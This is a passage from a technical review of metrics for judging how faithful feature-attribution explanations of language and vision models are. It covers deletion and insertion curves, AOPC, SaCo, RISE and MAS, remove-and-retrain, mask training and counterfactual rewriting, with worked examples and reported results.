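Researchers call this order MoRF, for "most relevant first". The reverse, LeRF or "least relevant first", tests the low end of the ranking. Bakish and colleagues call the two orders positive and negative perturbation. With a good ranking, LeRF removes the unneeded words first, so the output stays high and a larger area is better. Reversing ranking A gives outputs of 0.88, 0.86, 0.72 and 0.10, with an area of 0.74. Reversing ranking B gives 0.88, 0.74, 0.12 and 0.10, with an area of 0.56.

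Some studies report the difference between the two areas:

LeRF − MoRF = (area in LeRF order) − (area in MoRF order)

Taking the difference between the LeRF and MoRF areas protects against being misled by models whose output collapses as soon as anything is missing. For such a model, every ranking has a small MoRF area, even a random one, but the LeRF area is just as small, so the difference is close to zero. The patch-removal scores quoted earlier for CP-LRP and AttnLRP are such differences.

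An insertion curve starts from an input with everything removed and restores the highest-scored parts first. When a curve tracks a probability, the ideal area under it is close to 1 for insertion and close to 0 for deletion, according to *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024). Restoring the top k words leaves the same text as deleting all the others. For this reason, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that the insertion score equals the LeRF (least relevant first) deletion score if there are as many steps as features. The equality also requires the same removal operator, so it fails if insertion starts from a blurred image but deletion ends with a blank one.

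The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drops instead of the outputs:

AOPC = [1/(K + 1)] · Σₖ₌₀ᴷ (f₀ − fₖ)

A larger AOPC is better. Because f₀ and f_K are the same for every ranking of an input, AOPC and the deletion area always order methods the same way when computed from the same curves.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and correlation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency look only at the set *r* of top-ranked tokens:

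comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Both metrics come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text explanations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also credits ERASER with distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness.

The results depend on how many tokens *r* contains. With only the top word, comprehensiveness is 0.50 for ranking A and 0.05 for ranking B. With the top two, it is 0.60 and 0.45, so most of the gap disappears. Because of this, researchers often average over several sizes of *r*.

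The terminology also varies. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for a test that removes the least important pixels first, and lower scores are better.

Another option is to remove each input separately and correlate the scores with the effects:

correlation = corr(sᵢ, f(x) − f(x without i)) over all inputs i

This correlation measures agreement with leave-one-out, as Abnar and Zuidema did for attention rollout. In the example, deleting "dull" alone lowers the probability by 0.50, "long" by 0.10, "This" by 0.05 and "film" by 0.02. Like leave-one-out, the correlation handles redundant evidence poorly.

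| Metric | Ranking A | Ranking B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, MoRF | 0.35 | 0.50 | lower |
| Deletion area, LeRF | 0.74 | 0.56 | higher |
| LeRF − MoRF | 0.39 | 0.06 | higher |
| AOPC | 0.52 | 0.40 | higher |
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.50 | 0.05 | higher |
| Sufficiency, top word | 0.18 | 0.78 | lower |
| Rank correlation with leave-one-out | 1.0 | 0.4 | higher |

### Testing the sizes of the scores

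Deletion curves depend only on the order of the scores. Ranking B could come from scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, or from 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The second set would give a much more uneven heatmap, but the deletion area would be 0.50 for both.

Wu and colleagues object to this, and also to removing inputs cumulatively. In a picture of an elephant, the test removes the low-scored sky only after removing the elephant, so it can't measure how much the sky mattered while the elephant was visible.

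Their alternative for vision transformers is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). They sort the pixels by score, divide them into K groups of equal size, G₁ to G_K, and add up the scores in each group to get s(Gᵢ). They then replace one group at a time with the image's mean value and record the drop in the predicted class's probability, Δᵢ. For each pair of groups, the one with the higher score should cause at least as large a drop:

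SaCo = Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢⱼ · [s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)] / Σᵢ<ⱼ [s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)]

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if Δᵢ ≥ Δⱼ and −1 otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1. A pair in the wrong order costs more if the scores claimed a large difference between the two groups.

If each word in the example is its own group, ranking B has two pairs in the wrong order, because it places "This" above both "dull" and "long". SaCo is 0.25 if the scores are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. It falls to −0.15 if they are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, because the method then scores "This" much higher than the two words that should rank above it.

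SaCo tests attribution sizes only partially, because the coefficient is 1 whenever every pair is in the right order, regardless of the sizes. Ranking A would get a perfect score whether "dull" had 30% of the total attribution or 95%. Wu and colleagues applied SaCo to ten explanation methods on three vision transformers, and its results correlated only weakly with those of cumulative tests.

### AUAC and AU-MSE

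*XAI for Transformers* uses two other scores, which Bakish and colleagues later applied to LLaMA language models. The first, the area under the activation curve (AUAC), is an insertion score. The test starts with a sentence of only "unknown" tokens and restores the original tokens from most to least relevant, tracking the probability of the correct class. A higher AUAC is better.

The second, AU-MSE, is the area under a curve of squared errors. The test replaces tokens with "unknown" tokens, starting with the lowest *absolute* relevance, and records

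(y₀ − yₖ)²

where y₀ is the model's logit for the full input and yₖ is the logit after k steps. Lower is better. The absolute value matters because a strongly negative score also claims an effect on the output. In signed order, the test would remove the words that opposed the prediction first, and the logit should then rise. In absolute order, it first removes the words that supposedly did nothing, and the logit should stay the same.

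Both scores need a reference point, such as the score for a random order. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, *XAI for Transformers* reports an AUAC of 0.713 for attention rollout, which is closer to the 0.664 for a random order than to the 0.847 for gradient × input or the 0.908 for the paper's own LRP method. On digit images divided into small regions, rollout's AU-MSE was 115.2, much worse than the 69.8 for a random order.

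AU-MSE squares differences between logits, so it also has no fixed scale and can only be used to compare methods on the same model and task. In Bakish and colleagues' generation test, AttnLRP's AU-MSE was 7.6 for LLaMA-2 7B classifying film reviews and 66.4 for LLaMA-3 8B answering multiple-choice questions, but this doesn't mean its attributions were nine times worse for the second model.

### Which output to track in generated text

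A classifier gives one probability for its answer, but a text generator produces a whole sequence of tokens, each with its own probability. The experimenter can track a single token, the tokens of the final answer, or the whole response. For the whole response, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens y₁, …, yₙ:

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

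This sum grows with the length of the response. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the sum, F, by the number of tokens, n, and takes the exponential. The result, exp(F/n), is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the log-probability of a 200-token response falls from −40 to −60, the response becomes almost 500 million times less probable, but the geometric mean only falls from 0.82 to 0.74. A few tokens can still dominate the score. If the probability of one token falls from 0.9 to 0.0001, the log-probability of the response falls by about 9, as much as if the log-probabilities of 90 tokens each fell by 0.1.

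*DEX-AR* (2026) instead tracks perplexity, the reciprocal of this geometric mean. Perplexity rises as the response becomes less probable, so a *larger* deletion area is better. Readers need to check which quantity each paper tracks before comparing deletion scores across papers.

The experimenter normally generates the response once and then holds it fixed. After each removal, the model receives the altered prompt with the original response, and the experimenter records the probability of each response token. If the model wrote a new response after every removal, the test would compare the probabilities of different texts.

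When the response is held fixed, a removal test measures how probable the original wording remains, not whether the model would still reach the same answer. Suppose a prompt states that a ticket costs 12 dollars, and the model repeats this in its reasoning before giving the total for three tickets. If the experimenter removes the price from the prompt, it still appears in the fixed reasoning, so the probability of "36" may hardly change. The probability of "12" at its first appearance in the reasoning should fall much more. The price may therefore look unimportant in a test that tracks only the final answer but important in one that tracks the whole response.

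Shilpika and colleagues use the whole response to define the attribution score itself:

scoreᵢ = log [p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown)]

One way to make a token unknown is to average the model's output over every vocabulary token that could replace it, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. This is a version of leave-one-out with no fixed replacement. Sarpong and Commey call the expected output given only the remaining inputs a conditional value.

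### Which tokens to remove, and how many at once

Removing the tokens of a long prompt one by one would take thousands of runs. Yuan and colleagues divide the removable tokens into at most 20 groups of about equal size, so a test needs at most 21 runs. For images, they blur the selected regions and have the model encode the altered image. For text, they replace the selected tokens with padding tokens, which models use to fill unused space. Other studies remove whole sentences.

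Removal tests leave the chat template untouched. Its special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. Removing one could disrupt the response even if it carried no evidence for the answer, so a method could get a good score just by ranking such tokens highly.

Removal tests also differ in how they treat negative scores. Yuan and colleagues sort tokens by absolute score, so a token that strongly opposes the response is among the first they remove, and removing it may make the response more probable. Liang and colleagues sort by signed score, so they remove such a token last.

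### RISE and MAS

Most recent studies of generated text report two scores called RISE and MAS. RISE was originally the name of an attribution method, the one that covers an image with random masks. Its 2018 paper also proposed the insertion and deletion scores, and the name now often refers to those. The version that Yuan and colleagues use first rescales each deletion curve to run from 1 to 0:

rₖ = (fₖ − f_K) / (f₀ − f_K)

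RISE is the area under r. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), introduced by Walker and others in 2024, also takes the sizes of the scores into account. Let mₖ be the share of the total attribution, in absolute terms, that belongs to the tokens not yet removed. If the scores are proportional to the tokens' effects, m and r should fall together. MAS penalises any gap between them:

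MAS for deletion = area under (r + |r − m|)

MAS for insertion = area under (r − |r − m|)

For insertion, m is the share of attribution already restored.

For ranking A, the rescaled curve is 1, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125, 0, and the RISE score is 0.31. Attribution scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 closely match this curve, so the MAS is 0.35. Nearly equal attribution scores of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 would give the same RISE score but a MAS of 0.475. Unlike SaCo, MAS can penalise a method that ranks perfectly.

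The rescaling divides by f₀ − f_K, so it becomes unstable if removing everything barely changes the output. *FRInGe* (2026), which uses MAS for image classifiers, excludes images that fail an eligibility condition, so MAS and other metrics may cover different numbers of images in the same study. The condition depends on the model, the image and the baseline, but not on the attribution method.

*FRInGe* and Yuan and colleagues also replace each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. This hides any rise in the output after a removal and can only reduce the deletion area, so the reported scores look slightly better than scores computed from the raw curves.

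Liang and colleagues used RISE and MAS, where lower scores are better, to compare seven methods on the language model Qwen3-8B. The 1,243 examples covered retrieval, multi-step questions and mathematics. They removed tokens in 20 steps by replacing them with the end-of-sequence token. Their own method, DeltaTrace, had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. On the MATH problems, its RISE was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the next best method, FlashTrace. On a task where the model has to look up two keys, FlashTrace had the best RISE (0.068, compared with 0.072 for DeltaTrace), but DeltaTrace had the best MAS (0.118, compared with 0.163).

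DeltaTrace has an advantage in this test because it scores words by comparing the prompt with a version in which end-of-sequence tokens replace them, and the test removes words in the same way. AttnLRP, one of the methods it beat, doesn't use this comparison. The results show that DeltaTrace predicts the effect of this replacement well, but its lead might be smaller if the test removed words differently.

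### Predicting the effect of random removals

A deletion curve tests only a few combinations of tokens, all determined by the ranking itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use one metric of this kind and one that tests arbitrary combinations. They score "sources", which can be tokens, sentences or paragraphs. Their first metric, the top-k drop, is comprehensiveness on a log scale:

top-k drop = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the k highest-scored sources)

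Here X is the input and Y the generated text. The second metric, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is a rank correlation over *m* random removals:

LDS = rank correlation between p(Y | sources kept in removal j) and Σᵢ kept sᵢ, for j = 1, …, m

The sum of the remaining sources' scores predicts how probable the response will be. Suppose ranking A's scores are 0.60 for "dull", 0.20 for "long", 0.15 for "This" and 0.05 for "film". The predicted value is then 0.80 for keeping "long dull" and 0.20 for keeping "This film". The actual probabilities are 0.86 and 0.30, so the predicted order is right. An LDS near 1 means that the predicted order is right for most random combinations of sources.

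The LDS tests low and middling scores as thoroughly as high ones, but it assumes that the effects of different sources are additive. If either of two sentences is enough to support the answer, no pair of scores can predict both that removing one has no effect and that removing both has a large effect.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also turned random removals into a training signal. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each attention head:

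sᵢ = Σ over layers ℓ and heads h of θ_ℓh · (attention from the response to source i in head h of layer ℓ)

AT2 removes random sets of sources from training examples and fits the coefficients that best predict the effects. It can then score the sources of a new example from its attention weights, without further removals. It reportedly performs about as well as methods that need many removals for every example, and is several times more efficient. It also succeeds where a plain average of the attention weights is inaccurate. AT2 is trained to predict the same kind of quantity that the LDS measures, so one would expect it to do well on that metric, although the test examples are new.

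They also put AT2 to practical use by deleting the parts of the context it scored as unimportant, then having the models answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The answers improved. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a faithfulness score, though it shows only that the deleted text was unhelpful on average.

### Following influence through generated tokens

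In the ticket example, the price affects the answer mainly through the model's own reasoning. Many methods for generated text miss such effects because they attribute each response token directly to the prompt and then add up the results. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a correction called CAGE, which can use scores from any attribution method.

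CAGE attributes each generated token to all earlier tokens, including generated ones. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one for each generated token. With the results in a matrix A, the total influence along all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose the answer draws 20% of its influence directly from one prompt sentence and 80% from a reasoning sentence. The reasoning sentence in turn draws 10% from the same prompt sentence and 90% from another. The first prompt sentence gets 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28 and the second gets 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. A method that counts only direct influence would give the second sentence nothing.

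Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with five underlying attribution methods. The tasks were to list facts from the prompt, solve arithmetic word problems and answer questions about long passages. For each of 500 examples per task, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens in order of attribution and measured the probability of the original output.

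CAGE had a lower mean RISE and MAS than the direct version in all 120 comparisons. The improvement averaged 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks. The abstract's figure of 40% comes from a different test, which compares the attributions with the sentences known to be necessary for the arithmetic problems.

This is a fairer comparison than DeltaTrace's because both versions use the same underlying scores and differ only in whether they follow indirect paths. However, a win meant only a lower mean, and the margins varied widely. When the underlying scores came from removing single sentences, CAGE reduced Qwen 3 8B's RISE on the long passages from 0.305 to 0.230. When they came from context length probing, CAGE reduced RISE on the fact-listing task only from 0.185 to 0.184, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples. The listing prompts also contained only nine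 facts and an instruction, so each deletion curve had few points.

The benefit of the rescaling is less certain. In a check on 100 examples with Qwen 3 8B, it improved RISE from 0.212 to 0.186 when the underlying scores came from removing sentences. When they came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients, it worsened RISE slightly, from 0.346 to 0.351. Walker and Ewetz nevertheless conclude that leaving out the rescaling consistently degrades performance.

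### Vision-language reasoning

In a September 2026 study of models that reason about images in words, Yuan and colleagues present VTRACE, a method that also adds up all paths through the generated tokens. Unlike CAGE, VTRACE computes the direct scores from attention and divides them all by the largest one.

VTRACE also corrects an imbalance between image and text. Yuan and colleagues observed that existing methods ranked answer letters, punctuation and question words above the relevant part of the image. They mask the whole image, the whole text and then both, and measure how much the probability of the response drops each time. They use the Shapley value to split the joint effect between image and text, then rescale the image scores to match that split, which leaves the ranking of patches within the image unchanged.

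One study compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly using the model Qwen3-VL-8B. The model answered each question once, with its reasoning, and every method explained that same response. The image-only test removed only image patches, while the joint test ranked and removed patches and question tokens together. Compared with the best of the other methods, VTRACE raised the mean RISE insertion score by 6.8% in the image-only test and 7.1% in the joint test, and reduced the deletion score by 9.3% and 18.0%, respectively.

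The seven other methods didn't include a random ranking, so it isn't obvious how good these scores are. But insertion is equivalent to deletion in LeRF order, so the insertion score minus the deletion score is the LeRF − MoRF difference. This should be near zero for a random ranking, or slightly above because the curves are smoothed. In the joint test on MMStar, one of the benchmarks, the difference was 0.40 for VTRACE (0.581 − 0.180), 0.35 for FlashTrace and 0.05 for ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. ReAGent's ranking was therefore barely better than chance on these images and questions.

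Following indirect paths accounted for most of VTRACE's performance. Without it, the mean insertion score in the joint test fell from 0.610 to 0.470, and the deletion score rose from 0.187 to 0.273. Leaving out the correction between image and text changed the scores much less, to 0.602 and 0.200. The paper also shows a picture of an officer in which the patch with the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence and 2nd when VTRACE counted all paths. Unlike the removal scores, this example is evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

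VTRACE scored almost as well when the model's answer was wrong (a mean deletion score of 0.176 in the joint test) as when it was correct (0.171). A faithful method should score well in both cases, since a wrong answer also depends on something in the input.

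## What goes wrong when tokens are removed, and can it be fixed?

Removal tests rely on the assumption that the output changes because the model has lost evidence, but it may also change because the input is now out-of-distribution. Most language models were trained on few sentences with half the words missing, and most image models on few photos with black squares in them, so they may respond erratically to such inputs whatever the missing parts contained. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, warn that the strange input may be the main reason for a drop in the prediction.

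Each attribution method removes a different pattern of words or pixels, so the damage differs between methods and doesn't cancel out when they are compared. A method can score well by giving high ranks to whatever disrupts the model's output most when removed. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, had to guard against this when they trained a network, AHA, to produce heatmaps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. They expected that a network trained on single pixels would learn to exploit weaknesses in the model's architecture, so during training they ranked whole regions of the image, on grids of varying size.

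Hase, Xie and Bansal also argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) that training shapes how a model responds to ordinary sentences but leaves its response to garbled ones largely undetermined. That response may depend on the random seed and on tendencies the model had before it learned from the data. Two training runs could produce models that agree on every real review but disagree on masked ones. A removal test might then single out different words for each model, although the user wanted to know what the models had learned from the reviews.

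### The removal operator can change the ranking

Every way of removing tokens has its own side effects. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, so many implementations replace tokens instead to keep the length stable. Shilpika and colleagues advise comparing deletion scores only if they come from identical perturbations.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the operator matters for seven language models on four English datasets. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, which they call retrieval infill. They then computed how much of the prediction survived:

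retention = [f(top tokens kept) − f(empty input)] / [f(x) − f(empty input)]

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty input 0.50. If only "gorgeous seductive" remains, the probability is 0.72 and the retention is 0.79. If infilling turns the phrase into "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability falls to 0.61 and the retention to 0.39.

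They repeated the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution method beat, so 50% is no better than chance. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the win rates were:

| Method | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

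In the most extreme case, attention looks slightly better than the gradient with deletion but worse than chance with infill. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset for attention, five crossed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence, and on short texts the median gap between deletion and infill was only 1.7 percentage points. On long film reviews, the win rate was usually higher with infill. For attention on Llama 3.2, it was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves a badly degraded fragment.

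Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, but it doesn't show which operator is right when they disagree. They describe infill as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but it can produce text like "gorgeous a seductive an", which isn't normal English. They also accept that every intervention creates inputs the model wasn't trained on.

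Their random sets also show how much of a removal score can come from damage alone. In a separate test on steps of written reasoning, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a high comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of common-sense questions but a win rate of only 19%. That win rate means that removing random steps usually did more harm than removing the supposedly important ones.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four operators on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Two fill the removed patches with a value far darker or far brighter than anything in the test scans, and a third uses the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks all attention to the removed patches, so the model computes its answer without them. Some of the deletion areas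 are below; lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and gradient attention rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout. With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as removing patches in random order, and close to the one third expected by chance with three classes. The first few black patches apparently destroyed the prediction, whatever they covered. With attention masking, random removals did much less harm, and the differences between methods became visible.

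Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the operator. The best two methods were never more than 0.01 apart, so the results are better evidence that the operator changes the gap between the methods and a random order than that it changes which of those two ranks first. The study also covers only one model, which had an accuracy of 57% on 116 test samples.

Schinagl and colleagues found a similarly small reversal on 50,000 ImageNet photos. They compared AHA with MDA, which searches for the best order of patches separately for each image. MDA scored higher on insertion when the missing pixels were black (0.577 vs. 0.569), but AHA scored higher when they were blurred (0.666 vs. 0.656). Schinagl and colleagues average their main results over three fillings, which makes the results depend less on any one filling but hides such reversals.

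### Retraining on the reduced inputs

One way to make reduced inputs familiar is to train a new model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this method, called remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The experimenter removes the top-ranked 10% of pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the reduced images and measures its accuracy, then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels must have carried information about the label that the remaining ones could not replace.

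Accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it. Hooker and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining controls for the artefacts of removal, but part of the difference could arise because the retrained model can learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained model can learn to use different features from the original model. Suppose ROAR tests a faithful heatmap for the film-review model that used only ratings such as "3/10". The experimenter removes the ratings from every review, and the new model learns to use words such as "dull" instead. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that AOPC measures a particular model, whereas ROAR measures a series of retrained models and so mostly indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

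*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains the same point using mutual information, which here means how much information the reduced inputs still contain about the labels. This amount largely determines how accurate a retrained model can become. The original model affects it only through the attribution scores used to choose what to remove.

Redundancy also makes a flat curve hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies ROAR to the small photos of CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. For Grad-CAM and several others, it fell much earlier. Smoothing the heatmaps of the paper's own method improved its ROAR score to about the level of Grad-CAM's. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a new model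 can probably work out what was in scattered gaps but not in one large hole. ROAR may therefore reward smooth heatmaps, whether or not the original model used the whole region.

A retrained model can also infer the label from the shape of the removed region. If a heatmap outlines a ship and the experimenter blanks out the highlighted pixels, the blank area has the shape of a ship. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that Rong and colleagues traced this problem to high mutual information between the altered image and the mask. Their remedy, ROAD, fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the shape harder to detect.

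ROAD can also change how methods rank. On 5,000 ImageNet photos, Schinagl and colleagues found that MDA beat TIS, a method that removes subsets of patches, by 0.624 to 0.565 on insertion minus deletion. With ROAD's filling, TIS had the larger difference between LeRF and MoRF scores, 0.543 to 0.498. MDA's heatmaps were optimised for insertion and deletion scores, so some of its lead may have been specific to the fillings in those tests.

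For text, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) introduced Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the attributions after each round of retraining. If the new model has switched from ratings to "dull", the new attributions can pick out "dull" for the next round. This removes redundant evidence step by step, so a good method no longer scores poorly just because the first removal left a substitute. The study found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task, so it recommends no single method for general use.

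Recursive ROAR still tests a series of new models. It can also leak the label, because the choice of which words to remove depends partly on attributions that explain the target class. According to the study, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

ROAR requires too much computation for large models. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every method at each level of removal, so testing ten levels requires 50 training runs per method. Few recent studies of language models attempt ROAR. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that retraining tests ranked its new method and the older ones in the same order as its other tests did, but it doesn't publish the figures.

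### Training the model to accept masks

ROAR trains a new model for each set of removals. Training a single model that can handle any removal takes less compute, and the same model can then serve for both the task and the test, so the result doesn't depend on a substitute. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) does this by adding masked inputs to the fine-tuning of a masked language model, the family that includes BERT, so that masked sentences are in distribution by design.

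They measured the faithfulness of nine attribution methods on such models. Methods that themselves mask tokens became consistently more faithful, as expected if their measurements no longer included the damage. Because testing now took little compute, they could also search directly for the explanation with the best faithfulness score.

Hase and colleagues had already proposed a similar remedy, Counterfactual Training, which trains the model on inputs with missing features. They caution that it may not completely remove the influence of the random seed and the model's prior tendencies.

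Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make such training part of the definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. Under their definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention on the logit, so that |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
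- Validity: the model saw interventions of this kind in training, or its developers explicitly regularised it for them.

By this standard, replacing words with zero vectors in an ordinary language model does not measure faithfulness, however well the scores predict the result, because the test does not meet the validity condition.

The team's model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition because it was trained to fill in masked tokens. Training draws a noise level *t* between 0 and 1 for each text and masks each token with probability *t*, so the training texts range from intact to fully masked. A token's input attribution is the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, which is leave-one-out with a removal operator the model encountered in training.

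The definition usefully separates two ways a test can fail, but the input attribution automatically meets the agreement condition when a single token is masked, since its score is the observed change. The condition is a more informative test when several tokens are masked together, because leave-one-out scores miss redundant evidence.

The masks in training are also random, while a removal test deliberately targets the evidence. Suppose five words in a review reveal its verdict. Masking half of the words at random hides all five only about 3% of the time. Training therefore includes such inputs, but they are much rarer than in a removal test.

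The largest drawback of mask training is that it can't test an existing model. Basu and Chakraborty raise this objection to F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs before testing. They argue that it tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle such inputs, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use. The Guide Labs team avoids this problem by applying mask training to the model it deploys. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the loss in capability seems moderate. But someone using another company's model can't train it this way.

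### Replacing words with fluent text

If the model can't be changed, the experimenter can try to keep the altered text natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) do this in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* by using a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the words that an attribution method ranks highest. They trained their editors on sentences with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, each sentence followed by its label and the original text.

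In the test, the editor receives a sentence without its top-ranked 10% of tokens, together with the label that the tested model rated second most likely. It fills the gaps so that the sentence fits this label. If the tested model's prediction doesn't change, the editor repeats this with 20% of the tokens, then 30%, up to 50%. The fewer tokens the editor has to replace to change the prediction, the better the attribution method.

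Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one off-the-shelf and trained to follow instructions. They counted a rewritten text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of rewritten film-review sentences that were out of distribution when they used the gradient norm to choose the words.

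| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Attention masking | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

For the off-the-shelf model, the editors produced the smallest shares of abnormal text, followed by deletion. Attention masking did badly, although Poolpol and colleagues considered it the most principled operator for their scans. The attribution method also mattered. When words were chosen with KernelSHAP instead of the gradient norm, the share of abnormal text after deletion rose from 19.9% to 81.4%, so comparing these two methods by deletion would be unfair.

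The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning removes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise unusual text, so the fine-tuned model may simply have become worse at recognising such text. All the operators gave similar rankings of the attribution methods on this model, which supports Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's suggestion. On the off-the-shelf model, only the editors gave similar rankings.

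The gaps between attribution methods were small. With the Pythia-1.4B editor and the fine-tuned model, changing the prediction took an average of 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient norm, 44.6% when chosen at random, and 45.7% when chosen by integrated gradients. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because the study averaged over only five steps. On news articles with the off-the-shelf model, no method consistently beat random choice.

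The main weakness of this test is the editor, which adds evidence for another label as well as removing evidence. In "the film is dull", an editor that may change only "is" can write "isn't" and reverse the verdict. An attribution method would get credit for ranking "is" first, although the original prediction depended on "dull". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that the editor might also exploit shortcuts in the tested model, that rewriting long texts takes a lot of computation, and that they have tried the protocol only on classification.

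Zaman and Belinkov avoid unnatural text by using translations. They give a multilingual model the same pair of sentences in English and in another language, compute the attributions for both versions and match each word with its translation. The faithfulness score is the average rank correlation between the two sets of attributions. In tests with Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, gradient × input reached 0.72 when they combined the embedding entries by the Euclidean norm, but only 0.06 when they averaged them.

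This test has no out-of-distribution problem, but it measures whether a method's scores are consistent, not whether they reflect what the model depends on. A method that scored every word by its rarity, without using the model, would probably do well, since a rare English word often has a rare translation. The test can therefore expose inconsistent methods, but it is less able to confirm that a method is faithful.

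### Removing part of each token

The remedies so far still treat a word as either present or absent. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove only part of each token's vector, and more of it or less according to the token's score. For a token with vector xᵢ and an attribution score aᵢ between 0 and 1, the altered vector is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

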